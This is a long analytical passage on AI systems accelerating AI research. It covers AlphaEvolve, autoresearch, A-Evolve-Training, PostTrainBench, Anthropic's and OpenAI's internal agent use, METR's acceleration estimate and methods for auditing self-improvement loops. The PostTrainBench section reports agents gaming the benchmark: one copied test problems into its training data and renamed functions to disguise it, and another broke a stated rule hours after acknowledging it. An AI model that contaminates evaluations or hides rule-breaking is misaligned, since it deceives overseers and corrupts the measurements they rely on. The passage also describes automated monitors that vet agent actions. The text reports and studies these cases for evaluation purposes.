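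A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed several outside users. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the model's quality also improved. Inside Google, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of AI chips. It also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small store of fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. All these results come from Google's own account, so they only partly resolve Sun's objection.

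### How much a faster kernel can save

Google's two figures put a ceiling on what this kernel can contribute. If the kernel takes a share f of the training time, and the new version removes a fraction r of the kernel's own time, then

saving = f × r

The saving was 0.01. If "23 per cent faster" means that the kernel takes 23 per cent less time, r is 0.23 and f is 0.01/0.23, or 4.3 per cent. If it means that the kernel does 23 per cent more work per second, r is 1 − 1/1.23, or 0.187, and f is 5.3 per cent. So the kernel took roughly 4 to 5 per cent of Gemini's training time, and a kernel that took no time could save no more than that. This share is calculated from Google's figures; Google did not report it. It is a rough estimate because a true saving between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent would round to 1 per cent, which allows a share between about 2 and 8 per cent.

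If AlphaEvolve could cut the kernel's remaining time by another 23 per cent in every round, the savings on the first reading would be 1.0, 0.77 and 0.59 per cent of the original training time, and so on, and the total would never exceed about 4.3 per cent. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a program helps less and less as the other parts take up a larger share of the running time.

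AlphaEvolve can move on to those other parts. If it cut the running time of all of them by 23 per cent, the same chips could do 30 per cent more training in the same time. That would be a large gain for a company that spends billions on compute. But a second gain of that size would have to come from code the system had already optimised once. Klarna's result suggests that how much the code can be improved depends heavily on how well people have already tuned it. Google's engineers had presumably tuned Gemini's code much more thoroughly than Klarna had tuned its own.

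Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve's improvements made training more efficient for the Gemini models it runs on, so later versions of Gemini benefit from a kernel that earlier versions helped to write. (AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini 2.0 models when Google announced it, according to Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*.) But a faster kernel doesn't change what a model learns from a given amount of training. The next Gemini finishes training 1 per cent sooner, or gets about 1 per cent more training, and neither would make it noticeably better at proposing kernels. If AlphaEvolve works better with a newer Gemini, nearly all of the difference must come from other changes, mostly those made by the people who develop Gemini.

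### autoresearch: five-minute experiments on one chip

Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026, and anyone with a suitable graphics chip could run it. It's a stripped-down version, about 630 lines long, of nanochat, his code for training small language models. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes its three main files. One is fixed, and another holds the training code, which the agent may edit freely. A person writes the third, program.md, which contains plain English instructions for how the agent should do the research.

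The agent changes the training code, trains a small model for exactly five minutes and checks the model's score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the previous version. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. Lower is better, because a model that predicts text more accurately needs fewer bits. Measuring per byte instead of per token keeps the comparison fair when a change affects how the model splits text into tokens.

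Because each training run is limited to five minutes, the agent can improve the model either by making it learn more from each piece of text or by making the code faster, so that the model trains on more text. The limit also makes results hard to compare between machines, since a faster chip does more training in the same time.

Five minutes per experiment allows 12 an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour night. At that rate, luck alone will produce some apparent improvements. Suppose none of the 96 changes has any effect, but the score varies a little from run to run. The agent keeps a change whenever its score is the best so far. Counting the unchanged code as the first run, the nth run has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of changes the agent keeps is

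1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/97 ≈ 4.2

About four useless changes would therefore remain in the code by morning. At this scale reruns take little compute, so anyone can rerun the remaining changes a few times and drop those whose gains don't repeat.

freeCodeCamp, which describes a run on a 12-layer nanochat model, concludes that "surprisingly, it does actually work". For the loop to matter beyond small models, though, its changes also have to help larger ones. A five-minute test favours whatever makes a small model learn quickly at the start. A higher learning rate might win at five minutes and lose after five days, while a change that pays off only late in training would never survive. POISE, which also tested its changes on a small model, has the same difficulty.

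The experiments in autoresearch don't improve the agent, which is separate from the model it trains and much more capable. The trained model is far too small to edit code, so it never takes over the research. Only changes to program.md, the agent's prompt, could improve the next night's research, and Karpathy left those to people. He wrote in his announcement that "the human iterates on the prompt" while the agent iterates on the code. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a short guide to the project, likewise says that the person's job becomes designing the evaluation and the agent's instructions.

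### A-Evolve-Training: four rounds on a 30-billion-weight model

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop at Amazon on a model several orders of magnitude more expensive to train. They entered the NVIDIA Nemotron-Reasoning Challenge, a public contest in which all entrants post-train the same 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model to solve logic puzzles. For each puzzle, the model must work out a hidden rule, such as one that transforms a string of bits or an equation.

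Each round of the loop starts with eight identical coding agents. One reruns the unchanged training recipe to measure how much scores vary by chance, and each of the other seven edits the recipe to explore one kind of change, such as the mix of training data or the learning schedule. The agents launch the training jobs, fix failures and write up their results. A collector agent combines the eight reports and looks up the scores on the contest's public leaderboard. A meta agent then rewrites the search policy, a document that lists what the next eight agents should try, which settings they should start from and which ideas have already failed.

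No person intervened between the start of the first round and the final submission. The campaign lasted several weeks and gave these results.

| Round | Main approach | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Recipe written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Better training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining improvements and measuring noise | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Training harder on the weakest type of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 |
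| 4 | Rebalancing the data and choosing checkpoints differently | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. Its leaderboard gains of 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 show no sign of compounding, although scores near the top of a contest are harder to raise.

The collector read the leaderboard after every round and the meta agent used it to plan the next, so the 0.86 that Shi and colleagues call a held-out score isn't quite one by the usual definition. The human competitors could see their public scores too, so the comparison with them is reasonably fair, but all these scores may be slightly too high.

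### When the internal score stopped being useful

The agents measured their progress with an internal test, and for two rounds its score rose along with the leaderboard score. The obvious weakness seemed to be equation puzzles, where the score had long been stuck at about 0.65. In round 3 the agents found training data that raised the puzzle score to as much as 0.82 and the overall internal score to a record, but the leaderboard score hardly changed.

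In another experiment in the campaign, an agent gave equation puzzles less weight in training. The internal score on them fell, but the leaderboard score did not, so equation puzzles were evidently not limiting the model's leaderboard score. The meta agent then changed the search policy from seeking higher internal scores to seeking changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score. Round 4 produced the best entry of the campaign.

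Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery about research itself, because the loop changed what counted as evidence. That is somewhat generous, since they had decided in advance which score to trust. They had given the meta agent a "constitution", a set of rules it could read but not edit, under which the leaderboard was authoritative and a gap between the two scores was a signal to watch. The system diagnosed where the two scores had diverged and planned from that diagnosis. That is still useful research work, and many human teams have chased a misleading metric for longer. But the result comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

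It also shows how much a loop gains from a second, independent score, which Zhou's self-judging model lacked.

### What people had fixed in advance

Before the first round, people built and checked a working set-up that included the base model, the code for data preparation, training and evaluation, and the computer configuration. This starting recipe scored 0.80, and no later round added as much to the score. Every agent in every round began with a fresh copy of it. The constitution also required the meta agent to switch to a different kind of change if the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds.

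Shi and colleagues had first tried a looser design, modelled on a human research team, in which a data agent, a training agent and an evaluation agent passed unfinished work to each other. They think it failed because each agent built on the previous agent's accidental changes as well as its intentional ones. Telling the two apart means repeating a full training run, which is expensive at this scale.

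The final design therefore avoids the direct accumulation that a self-improving system would seem to need. No round starts from the previous round's winning weights or code, and lessons pass between rounds only through the search policy. The improved Nemotron model does not replace the coding agents or the meta agent either. It is trained to solve puzzles, and the results do not indicate that it would be better at running the next campaign.

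The researchers have also run the system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. They had no human results to compare these runs with, so they claim only that the loop can complete its work at those sizes.

### PostTrainBench: can agents work without a prepared recipe?

A-Evolve-Training's agents started with working code. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without that help. Each agent received a small base model, a target test, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. It had to find or make its own training data, write the training code and submit a better model. The benchmark used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and seven tests covering mathematics, programming, science, function calling (using software tools in the correct format), creative writing and health advice.

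The table gives averages over all the tests, with more weight on those where the companies' own post-training had added fewer points. The three later results come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which followed the same protocol.

| Model or agent | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Base models, given only the question | 7.5 |
| Base models, shown worked examples | 18.1 |
| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
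| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Trained by GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| Trained by GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer harness | 39.0 |
| Post-trained by the companies that made them | 51.1 |

Progress has been fast, considering that Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025. But the early gains were easier than they look, because base models often produce the right answer in the wrong format. A few worked examples in the model's context raised the average to 18.1 without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, but thought going much further would need stronger methods.

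Agents have already trained models that outscore the companies' official versions on narrow targets. One agent trained a Gemma model to score 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's official version. The agent optimised its model for that one test, while Google had to produce a model that could do many things. But on AIME 2025, the best agents in the TrainExplorer comparison averaged under 12 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the official models.

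Some agents broke the rules. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer in the original test, also had the most flagged violations, with 12 in 84 runs. In one run it copied programming problems from the test into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to write training data. At about the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. When an automated judge detected cheating in a run, Rank and colleagues gave that run the score of the untrained base model. In a repeating loop, undetected cheating would do more damage than a wrong score, because the next round would start from a model that had memorised answers and learned little else.

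### Agents that rarely change their approach

Almost every agent in Rank's test chose supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions. The agents then kept revising the same script with different data or settings, and some reached a tenth version.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this habit in 1,338 runs from the benchmark. It counted a change of strategy whenever an agent switched to another training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages. Everything else, such as adjusting the learning rate or fixing a bug, counted as a change in execution. Agents followed one training experiment with another 3,557 times and changed strategy in only 74 of those cases, or 2.1 per cent.

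The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by adjusting all of a model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained a small set of added weights. This difference appeared for every combination of test and base model.

Lim and colleagues then looked for the cause, using Claude Opus 4.6 to train the smallest base model. They gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a separate evaluator agent that diagnosed each trained model. With this help, the agent closed 75 per cent of the gap between the base model and the official one, compared with 49 per cent without it. But it still kept to its strategy, adopting all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On the evaluator's advice it once wrote a script for reinforcement learning, but it never ran the script.

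More compute didn't change this either. On school maths problems, the agent made about 90 per cent of its gains in the first half of its tokens, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the three tests used, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could be chance. Rank and colleagues had seen something similar with time. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, although GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the tenth.

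Keeping to one strategy can be reasonable, because a new approach may need most of the ten hours to start working. Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and this base model solved none of the AIME problems. Lim's group therefore tested whether switching would have improved the results. For each of three tests, they took one finished run, returned to a point partway through and told the agent to change to a particular strategy. With the same time remaining, the redirected run beat the original on all three tests, by up to 17.4 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept its existing strategy every time.

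The result is suggestive, but it rests on three runs, and the researchers chose the timing and the new strategy after seeing how the original run turned out. Human guidance worked less well when it came before training began. A reviewer persuaded the agent to spend most of its time on reinforcement learning for AIME, and the agent then stuck to that just as firmly, even repeating attempts that its journal already listed as failures.

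These experiments used an older model partly because, in preliminary runs, newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5) either gave very uneven results or trained on the test questions. It's therefore unclear how strongly the newest models show the same tendency.

A different harness can make an agent change strategy more often. TrainExplorer first has an agent read summaries of more than 300 research papers and list strategies that suit the task. It then changes either the data or the training method, never both at once, so that the cause of any gain is clear. With GLM-5.2 as the model, it changed strategy in 37.5 per cent of cases, compared with 9.5 per cent for Claude Code, and scored 7.3 points higher than the same model in Claude Code. On the smallest base model, removing the list of strategies lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change rule lowered it by 3.6.

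So agents can carry out a new strategy once something pushes them towards it. In TrainExplorer the push comes from a list of published methods, and in A-Evolve-Training from the rule about stalled scores, both of which people designed. On present evidence, an agent that had to decide for itself when a line of research was exhausted would usually decide too late.

### Training the agent that does the training

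In PostTrainBench and TrainExplorer, as in autoresearch, one model does the research and a different model improves. GLM-5.2 trains a model with at most 4 billion weights, and that model never trains anything itself. The agent's own capability stays the same from one task to the next.

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained the agent that does the post-training. They turned recent research papers into 281 practice tasks, each with a dataset and a working test, and had frontier models post-train small models on these tasks. They discarded sessions in which the frontier model cheated, made one of several common mistakes or failed to improve the small model. They then trained two Qwen models to imitate the remaining 324 sessions.

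| Agent | PostTrainBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before and after | 7.7 → 16.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before and after | 13.1 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 |

All of these agents ran in the same harness on the same hardware, which was less powerful than the benchmark normally requires, so their scores aren't exactly comparable with those in the earlier table. In this table, the larger Qwen model caught up with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 at post-training other models. A few hundred good examples were evidently enough to teach much of the routine work, such as choosing suitable data, checking the settings that control when a model stops writing, and studying specific failures before changing the recipe.

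This comes closer to a second turn of the feedback loop than anything else here, because the training improved the agent's ability to train models. But the training examples came from stronger models, so the gain resembles what Yue's group saw when a small model learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The result shows that a weaker agent can catch up, but not whether an agent could get ahead by learning from its own sessions.

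For the loop to repeat, the trained Qwen agent would have to produce the next set of sessions, and the filter would have to find some that were better than the agent's usual work. The filter could do this in principle, because it measures whether the final model improved. But each example would take a lot of time and compute, since Gao and colleagues allowed up to five hours per session. The agent would also have to train a model like itself, with 35 billion weights, which is nearly nine times the size of the largest model it has to train in PostTrainBench.

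## AI companies that use their models to build the next ones

At the leading AI companies, unlike in the PostTrainBench experiments, the improved model can take over the research from its predecessor. Anthropic's staff use Claude to help build the next Claude, then use that model to help build the one after it. The work covers everything that goes into a model, including low-level routines like those AlphaEvolve speeds up, and people still take part at most stages.

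### Who does which step

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) classifies how the company's researchers use coding agents, following a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI development into six phases. The table covers five of these phases, plus the decision to release a model. The labels are approximate because the mix differs between teams and changes within months.

| Step | Who does it in 2026 | Evidence |
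| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding what to work on and where to spend compute | People | High-level planning is a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write |
| Designing experiments | People, with AI assistance | Claude agents designed every experiment in one Anthropic project, after people chose the problem |
| Writing code and building datasets | Mostly automated for code, with people directing and reviewing | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code |
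| Running training and tests | Assisted, and increasingly automated | OpenAI's agents monitor runs much more than they did in January |
| Analysing results | Assisted | Claude can suggest a next step, but people judge which results to pursue |
| Scaling up, pausing or releasing a model | People | OpenAI reserves these decisions for its staff |

### Most of the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it can't trace every line Claude wrote and because other software generates some of the remaining lines. Google's equivalent figure was 75 per cent of new code in April, according to Tom's Hardware.

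The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The measure gives equal weight to a line that improves a training run and one that tidies up an unnecessary tool. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic lists this among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so those four years don't count as time saved in developing the next model.

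Human review of the extra code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Claude now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's essay a "bait and switch", according to Tom's Hardware, because it showed people writing code faster, not a system improving itself. The essay also does not separate gains due to AI assistance from those due to more compute, more data and human-led research.

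### Three tests of research work

Anthropic has a better measure of one part of the work. It gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

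Every model starts from the same code, so the comparison between models is fair. But the size of the speed-up depends on how much waste that code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The code that trains Claude presumably has too little waste left for a 52-fold speed-up.

In a second test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Progress was scored as the percentage closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared findings with one another. But people had chosen the problem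 and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The third test comes closest to measuring research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

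Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If Claude wins 64 per cent of the time when the researcher does badly and 20 per cent otherwise, it would match the researcher overall only if the researcher did badly on about two thirds of all decisions. The improvement between models is still informative, but a researcher can't use the better advice without knowing when to take it.

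### The 26 per cent that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

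Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. None of the measured work was at AL5, where the system would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with no person involved.

Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. In Zhou's experiment, a model was trained to win its own approval, and that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat. Anthropic has not reported training Claude to score well on this index, so ordinary bias is the likelier problem. For example, staff may write more about what Claude did than about how they corrected it.

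The scale's discrete levels may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large share of the work to AL4 by August.

Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up development. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74 per cent of the time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. If people spent as long supervising those tasks as they once spent doing them, there would be no speed-up. The speed-up could also be larger than 1.35 times, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work too.

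Supervision at AL4 can be mostly automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

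By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea adds a full workday to the count. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had grown too, which alone would allow more experiments.

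OpenAI's data on success rates are more useful. An AI classifier examined researchers' requests and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. These tasks would take a person at most one working day, while OpenAI's definition of an intern mentions tasks of several days. The data are compatible with that definition only because it includes human direction.

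The intervention figure may make the agents look less capable than they are, because it counts a one-line correction the same as a rescue. It may also make them look more capable, because it leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and those probably include much of the exploratory work that agents have the most trouble with.

### Benchmarks and real research

In Anthropic's supervision project, the agents had a score to improve, and they easily beat the human researchers. Much research has no such score, and whoever does it must also decide what would count as a convincing answer.

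In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from company data that benchmarks overstate how well agents handle real research. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than forecasters had predicted by extending METR's benchmark results. Naam thinks the benchmarks mislead because they contain mainly tasks that a program can mark, while much real work is messier.

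That is probably part of the explanation, but the tasks may also have changed. OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate higher-level work than they did in January. If researchers keep giving the agents harder problems, success on real tasks can stall even as the models improve, and sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google but little from Anthropic, which he says has not released data of the same detail and quality.

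### Is Anthropic moving faster?

Measuring the loop's effect means comparing how fast models improve with how fast they would have improved without AI assistance. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September 2026, Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more.

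METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to scores for unreleased models, compute data and about 15 staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) report all the estimates in the table except the first.

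| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's index and unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

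In its overall judgement, METR compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Its estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer, unreleased models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the original.

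Two of METR's caveats suggest that the acceleration may be smaller than it looks. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. So the assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on well-defined tasks, but weaker evidence that AI has doubled the pace of research in general.

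Outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help competitors go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

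Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model gave much higher figures in informal polls, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for faults including its small sample and the framing of its questions.

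A large individual gain can still mean a modest one for the company. If 55 per cent of the work became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the total would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time, so the company would move about twice as fast. Even if that 55 per cent took no time, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast.

The size of the acceleration also matters for Anthropic's own safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

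### Choosing what to work on

METR's interviews suggest that staff use Claude mainly as an assistant, and that fully autonomous contributions are still minor but may soon matter more. The largest role left to humans is setting the direction of the work by deciding which problem to study, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The post-training agents in Lim's study were poor at the last of these.

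Favaro and Clark give two reasons why this may not limit the loop for long. They argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at such work, so a person who only chooses directions can guide far more of it than before. They also suspect that models will acquire research judgement, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes a passage in which they expect that models could become able to design and train their successors "in the near future".

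In Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where models went within a few years from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems. He argues that both fields contain many accessible results that persistence can find. But models will probably get far less practice at AI research, because testing an idea for training may take an expensive run, whereas a proof checker can confirm a theorem.

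METR's assessment led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, lower than the AI Futures Project's forecast. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September.

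Doubters mostly accept that AI is speeding up research but question whether the speed-up can sustain itself. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. Smith also summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to come by.

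The investor Ben Horowitz named four conditions for a cycle of models building better models. Each new model must need less compute, train faster and be more capable, and the improvement must continue through later generations. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026), he thinks none of the four holds yet. Successive models have plainly become more capable, so his view on capability is hard to accept unless he means only the gains that a model produced by itself.

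We can't tell from current use whether models can choose research directions well. Planning makes up little of what OpenAI's agents write, partly because researchers seldom ask them to plan. A direct test would let a model and human researchers each choose which experiments to run from the same large set of proposals, give them equal compute, and compare their findings months later.

### What companies don't report

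Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this kind in October for *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. They found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. They also found no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI automates, the compute used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

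Anthropic's index gives one company's estimate of the first. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains why even this is hard to rely on. Nearly all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary company releases, so a company can choose what to measure and stop publishing when it likes.

The third quantity would reveal the most about the loop because it measures improvement rather than activity. To estimate it, a company would have to record who proposed each change to its training recipe and how much the change helped when tested. The company could then publish AI's share of the total improvement without revealing the changes themselves, which would avoid much of the risk McCandlish describes.

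## How to test whether the improvement process itself has improved

A company that recorded how much each AI-proposed change helped would know what its loop had achieved, but not whether the loop was getting better at finding such changes. Most published research doesn't answer that question either. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's audit of papers on recursive self-improvement separates claims about the system a loop produces from claims about the loop itself, and sets out the evidence each kind of claim needs.

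### Five claims

A loop's development score is the score it uses to decide which changes to keep. An audit is a separate measurement on held-out tasks, using a grader that doesn't share the errors of the loop's evaluator.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A better final system | The last version beats the first | An audit of both versions, with equal compute per task |
| Gains round after round | The system keeps improving as the loop runs | An audit of the version kept after each round, always on the same tasks |
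| Repeatable gains | The loop would work again | At least two audited runs of the whole loop from the same start |
| A better improver | A later improver gets more out of a given system than an earlier one | A swap test, which gives both improvers the same system and the same budget |
| Growing improver gains | Each new improver beats the last by a wider margin | Repeated swap tests, with the total cost |

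A study needs separate evidence for each claim it makes. A loop can produce a better system on every run even if some rounds within the run make the system worse. An improver can get better while the score of the system it works on levels off near the maximum. A loop can also deliver large, repeatable gains with an improver that never changes, as the AlphaZero loop did.

Development scores can't replace the audits. ECG-RSI, a loop for models that read heart recordings, cut the error rate on its own feedback set from 39.6 to 21.3 per cent in three rounds. Its gains on seven outside tests shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when results on three of the tests got worse.

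### Progress by chance

A night of autoresearch that tries 96 changes would keep about four of them even if all were useless. Chen, Zhu and Zheng find that a loop accepting any proposal that beats the highest score so far would accept an average of about 4.2 out of 99 useless proposals, provided the errors in the scores are independent. Nearly half of these would come from the first nine proposals, so the record looks like that of a loop that made real improvements and is running out of easy ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, the final development score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the first. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the development score would rise by about 5 points on average, while the average gain in an unbiased audit would be zero.

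Real loops can do better or worse than this. They usually test every proposal on the same tasks, so some of the luck affects all the scores equally and cancels out when they are compared. But an agent that sees its results can tune its proposals to those tasks. In Athanor, a system for post-training research, the best candidates' first score was higher than the average of their later scores in 19 of 23 cases, as would happen if they were selected partly by luck.

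Besides auditing the result, researchers can run the same loop with shuffled feedback to measure how much progress comes from chance. They can also require stronger evidence before accepting a change. One such rule, REUSE, cut false acceptances from as much as 20.7 per cent to zero in its developers' experiments.

### Judges that share the loop's errors

Held-out tasks don't help if the audit's grader has the same bias as the loop's own judge. Let b be the number of points by which the development judge overrates a system, and let λ be the fraction of that bias the audit's grader shares. On average,

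audited gain = true gain + λ × (b at the end − b at the start)

Suppose a loop learns to pad its answers without improving them, and its judge's overrating rises from 2 points to 12. An audit with λ = 0.6 then shows a gain of 6 points, even on tasks the loop has never seen. A judge from another company doesn't guarantee a λ of zero, since judges from other model families accepted many of the wrong answers in Zhou's self-judging experiment. The only way to estimate λ is to compare the grader with a reference whose errors are unrelated, such as an executable test of the same property.

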